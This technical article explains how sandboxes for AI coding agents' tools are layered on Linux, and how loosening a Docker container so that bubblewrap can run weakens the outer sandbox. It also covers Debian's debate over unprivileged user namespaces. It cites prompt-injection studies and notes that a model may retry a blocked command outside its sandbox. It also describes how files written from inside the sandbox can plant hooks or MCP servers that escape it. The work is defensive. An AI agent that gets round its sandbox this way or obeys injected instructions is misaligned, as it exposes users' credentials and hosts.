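# Nested sandboxes for AI agents' tools: when the inner layer weakens the outer one

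## What sandboxes for AI agents' tools are built from

An AI coding agent is a language model that works on software by running tools in a loop to read files, write code and run shell commands on a real machine. A sandbox limits which files, networks and other programs a running program can reach. Operators often keep the whole agent in one sandbox, and some also want a smaller one around each command it runs.

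Suppose a developer runs her agent in a container, a common kind of sandbox that gives a group of programs their own view of the machine. She asks the agent to set up a project that needs a package from a public repository. The package comes with an install script that strangers wrote and that she has never read. The container separates that script from the rest of her laptop, but the script can still reach whatever else is in the container, such as her source code, the agent's configuration and perhaps a token for her GitHub account. So she wants a second sandbox around the script alone. The container is then the outer sandbox, and the one around the script is the inner sandbox. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, supports this arrangement. Its built-in sandbox covers shell commands and can itself run inside a container or a virtual machine. In a container without special privileges,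 though, users have to switch that inner sandbox to a weaker mode, because of how Linux sandboxes work.

### Why operators confine an agent's tools

Some of the danger needs no attacker. A model can misread its task and write a command that deletes the wrong directory.

Packages contain other people's code, and installing one often runs that code. In *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, Bagmar and Saraf (2026) tested nine pairings of a model with a harness, the software that connects the model to its tools, on projects with untrustworthy dependencies. The agents reliably caught obvious misspellings of package names, but nearly all of them installed packages from untrusted sources. The same model could catch an attack with one harness and install the package with another, so a better model alone is not enough to prevent these attacks.

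Attackers can also use prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in content that the agent reads, such as a web page or a project's documentation. The model may follow these instructions as if the user had written them. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) cites an earlier survey of the open web that found 15,300 instances across 1.2 billion addresses, or about 13 per million. Some had harmless purposes, such as identifying bots. But the web-wide average is a poor guide to the risk for a project that somebody has chosen to attack. In another study that the paper cites, planted rule files and templates hijacked AI code editors in up to 84% of attempts. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public prompt-injection competition with 41 scenarios, 15 of which concern coding agents. OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta helped design the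 scenarios.

Podala Narasimha (2026), in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, concludes that nobody should treat the model as a security boundary, and he designs every control on the assumption that an attacker already directs the agent. Prasakis (2026), in *SideKernel*, assumes the same and adds that the cause doesn't matter, because a hostile instruction and a dangerous hallucination can produce the same command. This assumption is pessimistic but sensible for a sandbox, which acts on what a command does and has no access to the reasons behind it. Practice seems to lag, since fewer than 40% of the coding-agent users in Prasakis's survey ran their agents in a sandbox. He treats that figure as an informal signal because the survey had only 68 such users, recruited largely through his own network and university.

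### Parts that share the host's kernel

The kernel is the core of an operating system. It controls the hardware and decides what each process, or running program, may do. An ordinary process cannot read a disk directly, so it makes a system call, a request to the kernel to do something such as open a file, which the kernel either carries out or refuses. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* that this narrow interface helps security, because almost every attempt to read stored data has to go through the same call and can be checked there. When the install script in the container writes a file, its system call goes to the kernel of the host, the machine running the container.

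**Capabilities.** On traditional Unix systems, processes run by root, the administrator, bypassed all permission checks, and all other processes had to pass them. Since version 2.2, according to the Linux man-pages' *capabilities(7)*, Linux has divided root's powers into separate units called capabilities. One capability lets a process set the system clock, and another lets it load a kernel module, which is extra code for the kernel itself. An operator can thus let a time-keeping program set the clock without giving it root's other powers. The division is uneven. A single capability, CAP_SYS_ADMIN, covers mounting filesystems and so many other operations that *capabilities(7)* says it can plausibly be called "the new root". The host's kernel still handles the calls of a process that has lost capabilities, but it refuses more of them.

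**Namespaces.** A namespace gives a group of processes what appears to be their own copy of a global resource. Linux has eight types, according to the Linux man-pages' *namespaces(7)*, including ones for process numbers, mounted filesystems and network devices. In its own process namespace, the install script can list its own processes but not the agent's. In a network namespace without an outside connection, it has no network route for sending out the developer's source code. All of these processes still run on the host's kernel, which keeps their views separate.

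**User namespaces.** Creating most types of namespace requires CAP_SYS_ADMIN, which ordinary users lack. Since Linux 3.8, however, a process has needed no privilege to create a user namespace. The process gains a full set of capabilities inside the new namespace but remains an ordinary process outside it. According to *user_namespaces(7)* in the Linux man-pages, it can use those capabilities only on resources that belong to its namespace. It can change the hostname within a hostname namespace of its own, and it can mount certain kinds of filesystem, such as a temporary one in memory. It cannot set the clock, load a kernel module or mount a disk's filesystem.

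These borrowed powers make user namespaces useful for sandboxing. A process that has CAP_SYS_ADMIN in its own user namespace can create the other types of namespace, and so build a sandbox without the administrator's help. Bubblewrap, the small program that Claude Code uses for its inner sandbox on Linux, builds its sandboxes from namespaces. Linux developers call user namespaces "unprivileged" when an administrator lets ordinary users create them. User namespaces can nest up to 32 levels deep, and every level runs on the host's kernel.

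**Seccomp filters.** A seccomp filter limits which system calls a process may make. Linux offers every process many calls that a given program never uses, and a filter can block them. For example, an operator might block every call that the install script could use to mount a filesystem. The filter checks the call's number and direct arguments but cannot follow a pointer into the program's memory, so it can block the opening of files altogether but cannot tell one file name from another. Partly for this reason, the Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* says that filtering "isn't a sandbox" and describes it as a tool for people who build one. The calls that the filter allows go to the host's kernel.

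**Security modules.** Linux security modules add checks to the kernel's ordinary ones. AppArmor, which Ubuntu uses by default, applies a profile of permissions to each program. A document viewer's profile, for example, might let it read documents but not the user's passwords. An administrator normally decides on these profiles, whereas Landlock lets any process restrict itself without root. The installer could give up all access to files outside the project and the system libraries before it runs the package's script. The script and all its descendants inherit the restriction, and none of them can remove it. Salaün (2026), in *Landlock*, describes rules for files and network ports and, since this autumn, for capabilities and namespaces. The March 2026 edition had rules only for files and one kind of network port, plus some limits on contact between processes. Both modules work inside the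 host's kernel.

**Containers.** A container combines these parts. The *Application Container Security Guide*, from the US standards agency NIST, defines containers as a form of operating-system virtualization combined with a way of packaging software. Grattafiori, of the security firm NCC Group, lists the Linux components: kernel namespaces, control groups (which cap a group's use of memory and processor time), a reduced set of capabilities and a security module such as AppArmor. The agent in the example sees its own filesystem and processes, and may seem to itself to have a whole machine, but its system calls go to the same host kernel as those of other processes on the host.

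### Sandboxes that put another kernel in between

A user-space kernel is an ordinary program that handles system calls in place of the host's kernel. When the install script tries to open a file, the request goes to this program first. The best-known example is gVisor. It still shares the host's kernel, since it runs on that kernel and needs some of its services, but the script can no longer use the kernel directly. According to Podala Narasimha, this approach exposes less of the host kernel but slows down programs that make many system calls.

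A virtual machine provides more separation by imitating a computer that runs a complete guest operating system with its own kernel. The guest kernel handles the install script's system calls. If the script takes over that kernel, it controls the virtual machine, but to reach the host it must still exploit a flaw in the virtual machine monitor, the software that runs the guest, or in the host code that supports it. Anthropic describes a dedicated virtual machine as the strongest separation among the options it offers. MicroVMs such as Firecracker are virtual machines cut down to very few emulated devices, and Amazon uses them for Lambda and Fargate.

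Prasakis classifies sandboxes by whether they share the host's kernel. Containers, bubblewrap and Landlock belong to his shared-kernel class, while virtual machines and microVMs belong to his separate-kernel class. He has another class for sandboxes inside a programming language's runtime, which matter less for shell commands. A user-space kernel doesn't fit neatly into either of the first two classes, because the host's kernel is still underneath but most of the tool's requests don't reach it.

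### How one kernel flaw can defeat many layers

The kernel attack surface of a confined program is all the kernel code that the program can cause to run. A process that can only read and write files it has already opened has a small attack surface. A process that can also mount filesystems and configure networks can trigger far more kernel code, any of which may contain a bug.

The flaws that matter most here allow local privilege escalation, in which code already running on a machine gains privileges it was not given, often root's. On an ordinary server, an attacker must find a way to run code before such a flaw is useful. With a coding agent, the attacker's code may already be running, because the agent's work includes running other people's code.

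Suppose the install script exploits a flaw of this kind and gains control of the host's kernel. The kernel keeps the record of each process's capabilities and namespaces, and of the filters and Landlock rules that apply to it. Whoever controls the kernel can change those records, so five layers of sandboxing on one kernel can fail in a single step. Podala Narasimha counts a single kernel vulnerability as enough for an escape from a container. The layers can still keep an attacker from reaching a flaw. For example, a seccomp filter that refuses a system call also keeps the script away from any mistake in the code behind that call. Many flaws don't give an attacker control of the kernel, and only crash the machine or leak some of its memory.

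CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) entries are public records of such flaws, and each gives one known vulnerability a number. Almost any kernel bug might turn out to be exploitable, and often nobody can tell when the fix arrives, so the kernel's CVE team assigns a number to any bug fix that might matter for security. The team warns in the Linux kernel documentation's *CVEs* that many of these entries are irrelevant to any one system, which uses only a small part of the kernel's code. A raw count of kernel CVEs is therefore a poor measure of how easily a sandbox will break, which depends on whether the confined program can reach the faulty code and what it gains there.

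### The case for layers and what it assumes

Security engineers still like layers because every sandbox has mistakes in its code or settings, and a second one may hold where the first fails. Pirch and colleagues observe that operating systems combine several protections and argue that agents need the same. The two sandboxes in the example also do different jobs, since the inner one protects the developer's token from the script and the outer one protects her laptop from everything in the container.

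Suppose, for illustration, that a hostile script gets through each of two nested sandboxes one time in ten. If the failures are independent, it gets through both only one time in a hundred, so nesting is appealing. But layers on a shared kernel are not fully independent. If one script in fifty can exploit a kernel flaw that defeats every layer at once, at least one in fifty will get out, however many such layers the operator adds.

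The calculation also depends on the outer sandbox still failing only one time in ten after the inner one is added. Suppose the operator must loosen the container for the inner sandbox to run, and the container now fails three times in ten. The script still has to escape both, so it gets out three times in a hundred, which is better than one in ten. But Claude Code's own file tools, its hooks (commands that run automatically at set points) and the external tool servers it connects to run outside the per-command sandbox. An attacker who works through one of these has only the container to escape, and now gets out three times in ten instead of one.

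Some inner layers can only add restrictions. Another seccomp filter can only remove system calls from a process, and another Landlock layer can only remove access. By contrast, a process needs no capabilities to create a user namespace and gains all of them inside it, which Salaün warns can widen the kernel attack surface. An inner sandbox that starts by creating a user namespace needs the outer sandbox to permit that step.

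## How the inner layer makes the outer one weaker

On Linux, Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, both use bubblewrap for their inner sandbox. Bubblewrap can fail to start inside an ordinary Docker container because Docker's default settings block several of the steps it takes. To have both sandboxes, an operator must loosen the container's restrictions or accept a weaker sandbox inside it. Some operators give up one of the two instead.

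### What bubblewrap does when it starts

When the developer's agent runs the package's install script, it first starts bubblewrap, which builds the sandbox and then starts the script inside.

Bubblewrap first creates a user namespace, which gives it the CAP_SYS_ADMIN capability that most later steps require. Its manual page in Arch Linux, *BWRAP(1)*, mentions the alternative of installing bubblewrap as a setuid helper, which runs with root's powers whoever starts it. Debian has disabled that arrangement in its testing release because flaws in the helper could give ordinary users root's powers.

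Bubblewrap next creates a mount namespace, which starts with an empty in-memory filesystem, and attaches the directories that the script may see. According to OpenAI's *codex-linux-sandbox*, Codex has bubblewrap attach the whole file tree read-only, make the project directory writable, and then make sensitive parts of the project, such as Git's version-control records, read-only again. Codex also has bubblewrap create a process namespace and, if the script should have no network access, a network namespace.

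Inside the process namespace, bubblewrap mounts a fresh copy of /proc, a virtual directory where the kernel lists running processes and many of its own settings. Many ordinary programs read /proc. The fresh copy lists only the processes in the sandbox. Bubblewrap then drops its capabilities, so by default the script starts with none.

The order of these steps matters, as a bug in Codex showed in March 2026. Bubblewrap automatically creates a user namespace for ordinary users but not for root, and many containers run their programs as root. Root in a container usually lacks CAP_SYS_ADMIN, so bubblewrap failed when it tried to create the other namespaces. OpenAI's *always unshare bwrap userns* changed Codex to always request the user namespace explicitly. A process that can create its own user namespace has enough privilege to build the sandbox, even in a container where root does not.

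### Why a default container refuses

Docker's default seccomp profile lists the system calls a container may make and blocks the rest, around 44 of more than 300. According to Docker, the blocked calls include those for mounting and unmounting filesystems, changing the root directory, and joining or creating a namespace.

For most of these calls, the filter only repeats a check that the kernel makes anyway, since processes in a default container don't have CAP_SYS_ADMIN. User namespaces are the exception. Creating one requires no capability, as Docker points out in its notes on both calls that can do it, so the filter is what blocks it. Datadog Security Labs' *Container security fundamentals part 6* shows the difference. An attempt to create new namespaces failed with "Operation not permitted" in a standard Ubuntu container but succeeded in a container without the filter.

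Programs use the same system call, clone, to create namespaces and to start ordinary processes, so a seccomp filter that blocks namespace creation has to check the call's arguments for a request for a new namespace. A newer version of the call, clone3, puts that information in a structure in memory, where the filter cannot read it. Since 2021, Moby, the open-source project behind Docker, has made clone3 appear not to exist, so programs fall back to clone, which the filter can check.

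The calls that the profile allows also depend on the capabilities the operator grants. A copy of a Docker-style profile on Rust Digger, a catalogue of software packages, lets containers with CAP_SYS_ADMIN make the mount and namespace calls. Docker applies this rule when it starts the container, so a capability that a process later gains in its own user namespace doesn't relax the filter. If the filter allowed only the creation of a user namespace, bubblewrap would still fail at its first mount. On hosts with AppArmor, Docker's default AppArmor profile for containers also forbids mounting.

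Mounting /proc can fail even when the filter lets everything through. Container runtimes, the programs that set up containers, cover parts of /proc that would reveal or change too much about the host. If a process sees a partly covered /proc, the kernel won't let it mount a fresh copy in its own user namespace, because that copy would expose the covered parts. Anthropic lists this as a known problem with Claude Code's sandbox in containers without special privileges.

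### What the refusal keeps out of reach

A process that becomes root in its own user namespace can mount some kinds of filesystem. It can also create a network namespace, write packet-filtering rules there and configure traffic control, the part of the kernel that decides the order in which packets leave the machine. The host's kernel carries out these requests with code that only administrators could run for much of its history.

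Engineers at Cloudflare, which runs network infrastructure for many websites, found an example by accident. Lawler recounts in *CVE-2022-47929* that they were trying out traffic control in 2019 when a particular queue setting crashed the kernel. The documentation ruled out that setting, but the code accepted it. The engineers reported the bug but didn't think it very important, since only root could change such settings.

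In 2022, while working on restrictions for user namespaces, they went back to the old report and found that an ordinary user could trigger the bug from inside one. The crash also occurred with the virtual network interfaces that containers normally have, so an unprivileged process in a container could bring down the whole host. The fix makes the kernel reject the setting. Lawler urges administrators to install the fix and to consider limiting who may create user namespaces, because code that normally requires root "is often under-tested and buggy".

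This flaw is modest for a kernel flaw, since it stops a machine but doesn't give an attacker control of it. Still, it shows how Docker's defaults help. In a default container, no process can configure queues or create the user namespace that would let it do so, so none can reach the faulty code. If the operator allows user namespaces so that bubblewrap can run, any process in the container that can create one can reach that code.

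### Loosening the container

OpenAI publishes an example "secure" dev container, a container set up for software development, in which customers can run Codex. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI in GitHub Codespaces*, shows that its settings explicitly grant three capabilities and turn off both the seccomp filter and the AppArmor profile. Two of the capabilities are unrelated to bubblewrap, and OpenAI's *Containerized Development* explains that the container needs them to install a firewall that limits outgoing connections to an approved list. Vaughan writes in *Running Codex CLI in Devcontainers and Docker Sandboxes* (2026) that bubblewrap needs the third, CAP_SYS_ADMIN, and also needs the seccomp filter removed.

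These settings remove far more restrictions than the one that blocked bubblewrap. Without the filter, the container regains access to all of the roughly 44 system calls it blocked. These include the calls for io_uring, a fast input/output interface that Docker blocks because attackers can use its vulnerabilities to break out of containers. The filter also blocks the kernel's cryptographic interface because of a privilege-escalation flaw, CVE-2026-31431. Docker recommends not changing the default profile.

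Granting the container CAP_SYS_ADMIN also weakens the outer sandbox considerably. Unless Docker puts the container in a user namespace, the capability applies in the host's user namespace, unlike the limited version a process gets in its own. A program running as an ordinary user in the container doesn't hold the capability, but one that becomes root there does.

In return, the developer gets a working inner sandbox. By default, Codex lets a command read most files but gives it no network access, so a hostile install script might find her token but couldn't send it anywhere. An operator can get this protection while weakening the outer container less. aibox, a tool that generates container settings for coding agents, turns off only the seccomp filter when a user selects Codex, and warns against granting CAP_SYS_ADMIN. That can be enough for bubblewrap to work, although Docker's AppArmor profile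 may still block its mounts on some hosts.

A custom seccomp profile is narrower still. An operator could replace Docker's default profile with one that allows the namespace and mount calls but still blocks io_uring and the other calls the default blocks. The remaining weakness is that processes in the container can now create user namespaces, which bubblewrap requires.

### Weakening the inner sandbox

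Claude Code has a setting, enableWeakerNestedSandbox, for containers in which bubblewrap can't mount a fresh /proc. It makes the sandbox reuse the container's existing /proc. The rest of the sandbox is unchanged, so the install script still has a restricted view of the files and restricted network access.

The script can, however, read the container's /proc, which lists all the container's processes, including the agent and any servers it has started, with details such as the command line that started each one. Command lines sometimes contain passwords or tokens. Anthropic writes that the setting "considerably weakens security" and that users should turn it on only when something else, such as the outer container, already provides the isolation they need.

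Despite its broad name, the setting helps only when bubblewrap has created its namespaces but can't mount a fresh /proc, which is the failure behind the error message that Anthropic quotes. In a container with Docker's default filter, bubblewrap fails much earlier, when it tries to create the namespaces, so reusing /proc doesn't help. The operator would probably have to weaken both sandboxes, first loosening the filter to allow the namespaces and then turning on the weaker mode because mounting a fresh /proc would still fail.

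In January 2026, when Codex relied mainly on Landlock, OpenAI changed it to continue with Landlock alone if the system denied it a user namespace. OpenAI's *add bwrap support* introduced bubblewrap in February and made Codex retry automatically without a fresh /proc where the host or container forbids that mount. An OpenAI code comment from the same period nevertheless describes the fresh /proc as "the secure default".

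By April, Codex used bubblewrap as its standard sandbox for files and kept Landlock only for users who select it. Codex also tests bubblewrap before running any commands and warns the user about known failures. In restrictive containers, it has an option to skip mounting a fresh /proc. Since Codex starts from a read-only view of the whole file tree, skipping that mount presumably leaves the container's own /proc visible, much as in Claude Code's weaker mode.

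The warning is better than a silent fallback because a user who knows that the inner sandbox is missing can move her credentials out of the container or refuse to run a suspicious package.

### Dropping a layer

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that users who run Codex in a container and intend the container to be the security boundary can switch Codex to full access, so that it won't try to create a second sandbox. The container can then keep Docker's default filter and capabilities, and processes inside it still can't reach the kernel code behind user namespaces.

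As a result, nothing separates the install script from the rest of the container. OpenAI warns that a malicious project could then send out anything available in the container, including the user's Codex credentials, and advises using this arrangement only with trusted repositories. But a large part of the reason for having a sandbox is to run code that nobody has checked. The risk is smaller if the container holds little worth stealing. In Anthropic's own cloud sessions, for example, a proxy outside the sandbox keeps the user's GitHub token, and the session receives only credentials with a limited scope.

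An operator can also drop the outer layer and run the agent directly on her laptop, with a sandbox around only its commands. Docker's restrictions then no longer apply, but the laptop's own may still block the sandbox. Ubuntu, for example, restricts user namespaces unless an AppArmor profile exempts bubblewrap. The parts of the agent outside the command sandbox also run with her full access to the laptop, and Anthropic doesn't consider that sandbox sufficient on its own for fully unattended work. Anthropic offers a separate package, the sandbox runtime, that puts the whole agent inside a single bubblewrap layer, but still labels it a beta research preview.

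Sometimes the inner layer disappears without anyone choosing to drop it. If a required program such as bubblewrap is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands without its sandbox. If bubblewrap is present but a command fails inside the sandbox, the model may retry it outside. The user normally has to approve the retry, but not in the mode that skips permission prompts. In an unattended container where bubblewrap cannot start, every command could end up running outside the sandbox while the operator might still believe there were two layers. Administrators can turn off both behaviours, so that Claude Code does not start without its sandbox and never retries a command outside it.

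Vaughan writes that Codex similarly falls back to full access when bubblewrap can't create a user namespace, but OpenAI's documentation doesn't support this. *Sandbox* describes a warning at startup, and under the instructions for containers, users select full access themselves.

### Who gains the added reach

An operator loosens a container for one program, the launcher that builds the inner sandbox. Bubblewrap, one such launcher, needs its capabilities only during that setup, and a published change to its source code makes it drop them as soon as the privileged steps are over. The added risk would be small if no other program could use the new permission.

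A command inside the sandbox, such as an install script, starts without capabilities. But if nothing prevents it from creating another user namespace, it receives a full set there and can reach the same kernel code as before. Bubblewrap's --disable-userns option prevents this. It limits the number of user namespaces to one, then moves the command into a nested namespace that cannot raise the limit. Before starting the command, bubblewrap tries to create one more user namespace and stops if the attempt succeeds.

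Bubblewrap leaves this option off by default. On the security mailing list oss-sec, Solar Designer guessed that a general ban would break programs such as Firefox, which use namespaces for their own sandboxes. A coding agent could run into the same problem when it tests a website in a real browser, but most installations and builds should work without further namespaces. OpenAI's list of what Codex requests from bubblewrap includes the new user, process and network namespaces but not this option. Operators who have loosened a container for an agent should check whether their version sets it.

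Even with the option on, only the confined command loses the permission. Docker applies the same filter to every process it starts in the container, and the processes outside the inner sandbox keep whatever the operator has allowed. In Claude Code there are quite a few of these:

- The built-in tools for reading and editing files and for fetching web pages follow Claude Code's permission rules and not the sandbox's. A rule that hides a file from sandboxed commands doesn't hide it from the tool that reads files.
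- Hooks, language servers (programs that analyse code for an editor) and the helper command that fills the status line run with the user's full access.
- So do local MCP servers, which connect the model to external tools and data through a standard called the Model Context Protocol.
- Commands that the user has excluded from the sandbox run outside it as well. Users often exclude Docker's own commands, because they don't work inside.

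Codex draws the line elsewhere. OpenAI describes its sandbox as covering Codex's built-in file operations as well as the commands it starts.

Suppose the developer has loosened her container and an attacker has taken over the package that one of her MCP servers comes from. That server can now create a user namespace, become root in it and exploit any flaw in the kernel code this exposes, such as the one in traffic control if the host lacks the fix. In a default container, the same server could have stolen her token but would have found it much harder to reach the host. With `--disable-userns` on, the install script would have less access to the kernel than the trusted parts of the agent around it.

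Files can also carry an attack out of the inner sandbox. A command that can change the agent's configuration could add a hook or an MCP server, which the agent would run outside the sandbox the next time it starts. Codex protects its own configuration and Git's records by making them read-only. Anthropic's sandbox runtime blocks writes to shell startup files and to several files that Git and Claude Code act on, but on Linux it builds its list of blocked files only at startup. The list doesn't cover a repository created later in the session, so Anthropic advises reviewing such files after an unattended run.

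### Containers that run inside a user namespace

In April 2026 the Kubernetes project, whose software runs containers across many machines, announced that its support for user namespaces was ready for general use and presented it as a gain in security (Kubernetes, 2026), which seems to contradict the argument so far. An operator turns the feature on by setting hostUsers to false for a pod, a group of containers that run together. Kubernetes' *User Namespaces* explains that the users inside the pod are then mapped to different users on the host, and that no two pods on one machine get the same mapping. As in any user namespace, root's powers inside the pod don't apply outside it.

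Running a pod in a user namespace strengthens the outer sandbox. The container runtime, which is already privileged, creates the namespace before the workload starts, so the workload needs no permission to create one. The seccomp filter and the host's settings still control whether the workload can create its own. Lawler mentions a switch in Debian's kernels that lets only root create user namespaces. With that switch set, a runtime running as root could still place pods in user namespaces, but the agent's commands inside the pod could not create any.

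An operator might place an agent's pod in a user namespace and then loosen its other restrictions so that bubblewrap can start. The user namespace makes this less harmful, because a process that obtains CAP_SYS_ADMIN, if the operator grants it to the pod, can't use it directly on the host's own resources. But the user namespace doesn't remove bugs in the kernel code that the capability exposes. A process in the pod that creates its own user and network namespaces can still configure traffic control, and on a host without the fix for CVE-2022-47929, it could crash the machine by doing so.

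## The case for leaving user namespaces open: Debian's choice

Bubblewrap cannot build a sandbox for an ordinary user unless the system lets that user create a user namespace. Debian, the Linux distribution on which Ubuntu and many others are based, has allowed this by default since its 2021 release, bullseye. Before that, only root could create one, and Debian's developers argued in public for years about whether to change this. They were thinking of browsers and desktop programs, but much the same reasoning applies when an operator loosens a container so that bubblewrap can run inside it.

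### The argument premise by premise

Simon McVittie, who maintains Debian's bubblewrap package, summarized the reasoning on the oss-sec mailing list in April 2024 as a trade-off between the attack surface of the kernel and that of ordinary programs (McVittie, 2024). If only root can create user namespaces, attackers have fewer ways to attack the kernel. But bubblewrap and Chromium's sandbox then work only as setuid helpers, and a mistake in a setuid helper can give an attacker root access. Letting every user create user namespaces means these programs need no special privileges, but users then depend on more of the kernel being secure.

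The case for leaving user namespaces open starts from the need to sandbox ordinary programs, which hardly anyone in the debate denied. A browser runs code from every site its user visits, and Beaupré (2020), in *Bug#898446*, called it a "huge gaping hole" and his main security concern. Smaller programs have the same problem. Debian's *bubblewrap kernel requirements* gives the example of thumbnails. Drawing one means decoding an image file, and a malicious file can exploit a bug in the decoder, so the glycin library runs its decoders inside bubblewrap.

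The next premise is that an ordinary user has no other good way to build such a sandbox. Obenour (2024) wrote in the same oss-sec discussion that without unprivileged user namespaces, creating a sandbox becomes "a privileged operation". She thought Landlock combined with seccomp was a much better solution, but doubted that it could yet do everything browsers need, and she knew of no good solution for containers. Landlock has gained features since then, so this premise could weaken over time.

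Some programs run without a sandbox when unprivileged user namespaces are disabled. In the Arch Linux forum thread *Recent Glycin sandboxing vs. unprivileged user namespaces*, a user who had disabled them reported that the session logs were filling up with warnings that glycin, an image-loading library, was running unsandboxed. The images presumably still appeared, so a user who never read the logs would have had no reason to notice the missing sandbox.

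The argument also depends on setuid helpers being dangerous, and bubblewrap's history supports this. Debian lists three flaws, from 2016, 2020 and 2026, that could give an ordinary user root's powers if bubblewrap was setuid. *bubblewrap CVE-2026-41163* (McVittie, 2026) reports that the latest flaw affects versions 0.11.0 and 0.11.1 if installed setuid, and that version 0.11.2 fixes it. An ordinary installation isn't vulnerable, because bubblewrap then has no extra powers for an attacker to take over. Still, three flaws in ten years is not many, and bubblewrap is tiny compared with the kernel code that user namespaces expose. The danger of setuid helpers is a good reason to avoid them, but it doesn't settle whether they are riskier than open user namespaces.

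Finally, a closed default protects only the people who leave it closed. In Debian's discussion, Bastian (2020) asked how the default helps if common software such as Chromium requires user namespaces and everybody therefore enables them. This is a good argument for desktops but a weaker one for servers, many of which never run a browser.

### How far the argument reaches into a container

A hostile web page that takes over an unsandboxed browser can read everything the browser's user can read. Opening user namespaces exposes more of the kernel, but Debian's developers accepted that because it allows sandboxing for browsers that would otherwise have none.

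The developer's container already confines the install script. Opening user namespaces in that container so that bubblewrap can run adds a second boundary but weakens the first. The developer gains less than the browser user does, and she loses some protection that the browser user never had.

This is the main objection to applying Debian's argument to nested sandboxes. The inner sandbox is still useful because only it keeps the script away from her token. But Debian's developers compared having a sandbox with having none, so she can't infer from their conclusion whether two sandboxes are better than one strong one.

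The premise about setuid helpers also fails in a default container, because Docker's restrictions would stop a setuid bubblewrap too. With user namespaces closed in the container, bubblewrap doesn't run either way, so keeping them closed doesn't push anyone towards a dangerous helper.

Debian's argument fits much better if the developer runs her agent directly on the laptop and sandboxes only its commands. Without that sandbox, the install script would have all of her access, just as a hijacked browser would without its own.

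An operator can also allow ordinary users to create user namespaces on the host, as Debian does by default, and still block them inside containers, because Docker's filter applies whatever the host allows. On a Debian laptop with default settings, the browser can use user namespaces for its sandbox while the agent's container cannot use them.

### The switch that the kernel's developers refused

Debian began restricting user namespaces in 2013, soon after Linux first let ordinary users create them. It patched its kernel to add a switch, kernel.unprivileged_userns_clone, which an administrator could set to 1 to let all users create user namespaces or 0 to reserve them for root. Debian set it to 0 by default. The patch was "out-of-tree" (not part of the official kernel), so Debian had to carry it over to each new version.

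In January 2016 Kees Cook, who worked on security for Google's Chrome OS, tried to get a similar switch into the official kernel. His patch, *sysctl: allow CLONE_NEWUSER to be disabled* (2016), offered three settings. The default left user namespaces open to everyone, the second allowed them only to processes with certain root capabilities, and the third turned them off entirely until the next restart. Richard Weinberger, another kernel developer, had been unenthusiastic about an earlier version because he thought hiding "a scary feature behind a knob" neither improved it nor helped anyone find its bugs. He supported this one because user namespaces were still causing many problems and distributions were turning them on by default.

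Eric Biederman, who maintained user namespaces, rejected the patch. His best argument was that the switch would not fully protect administrators who used it only after hearing of a new flaw (Biederman, 2016). Turning the switch off would block new user namespaces but leave existing ones running, and a process already inside one could still exploit the flaw. The administrator would have to restart the machine, and Biederman expected many to get this wrong. He had also warned that the switch could make systems less secure as more programs came to use user namespaces for sandboxing, and named Chrome as an example.

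Cook answered that he was proposing the switch for servers, not desktops. He had in mind servers that run a distribution's ready-made kernel and no containers, where an intruder with an ordinary user's access tries to become root. Their administrators would set the switch at boot and never change it, so no namespaces would be left from before it was set. He thought developers should give these users a choice after three years of vulnerabilities with "no end in sight".

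Cook made his best point in March, after Serge Hallyn, another developer, objected that other parts of the kernel, including the code for virtual machines, also had plenty of flaws. Cook replied that an administrator can choose not to load those parts, whereas a distribution's kernel offered no such option for user namespaces. That answers Biederman for a server that never needs the feature. It helps less on a machine that runs coding agents, where one program needs user namespaces and many others don't, because Cook's switch could not allow them for one program and block them for the others. Ubuntu later built a restriction that works program by program.

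As a compromise, Biederman suggested limiting how many user namespaces each user could create, and Cook accepted because a limit of zero would do what he wanted. Biederman posted the patches in July, and Linus Torvalds, who leads the kernel's development, merged them for Linux 4.9 in *Commit 14986a34*. In the July message that Cook answered, Biederman explained that the limits would also let a sandbox reduce the attack surface of whatever runs inside it. Bubblewrap's --disable-userns option now uses them for this purpose.

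Debian meanwhile kept its own switch. McVittie, who stresses that he heard this second-hand, believes Debian's developers saw no point in submitting it to the official kernel, because the same maintainer would have refused it again.

### How Debian changed its mind

In May 2018, Laurent Bigonville asked Debian in *Bug#898446* to reconsider its restriction on user namespaces. He wrote that Firefox had begun to use them for its security, and that Debian's patch, described in its own text as a short-term solution, was still in place after five years. Ben Hutchings, one of Debian's kernel maintainers, replied that the restriction "still mitigates a significant fraction of the security issues" that people find in the kernel (Hutchings, 2018).

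By April 2020 Hutchings had come round to changing the default. In a message he discussed again that October (Hutchings, 2020), he wrote that Debian shouldn't keep patching the switch into its kernel forever. He proposed opening user namespaces by default and pointing administrators who wanted them closed to the official kernel's limit, but he wanted the team to decide together.

Salvatore Bonaccorso then made the most direct argument for keeping user namespaces closed. He thought that doing so had spared Debian "a couple of" urgent security fixes, and that doing so for one more release would spare it others. He called this "more a gut feeling" and conceded that it might not be a strong enough reason. Bastian replied by asking what a default was worth if everybody changed it.

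Jordan (2020) accepted that user namespaces would remain a way to attack the kernel for the foreseeable future, because the kernel is too big for anyone to fix all its bugs. But he also saw drawbacks to Debian keeping them disabled. Sandbox and container tools had come to depend on them, most other distributions had enabled them, and developers might stop caring about Debian or make a special setuid version for it with its own security problems.

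Beaupré was willing to trust the security team's instinct but asked for data, including examples of the vulnerabilities. He suspected that Debian had "the worst of both worlds", because many programs that use user namespaces got around the restriction by running as root. Both sides were weighing kernel flaws that the old default had blocked against attacks on browsers and other programs that better sandboxes might have contained, but neither side had counted the flaws or the attacks.

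Hutchings announced the new default on 13 December 2020, with Debian's packages of Linux 5.10. He acknowledged that the feature had "exposed more security issues in the kernel", but wrote that the benefits of more widespread sandboxing "probably now outweigh this risk" (notice later extended to cover another change; Bonaccorso and Hutchings, 2021).

Debian's release notes for bullseye sound more certain than Hutchings's notice, which *Bug#987777* (2021) shows was the editors' starting point. In the published *Issues to be aware of for bullseye*, Debian says it is "now confident" that the benefits outweigh the risk. Hutchings had pointed to the spread of sandboxing, which anyone could see in the growing list of programs that used it. The release notes add that the implementation of user namespaces "has matured", but cite no evidence for this.

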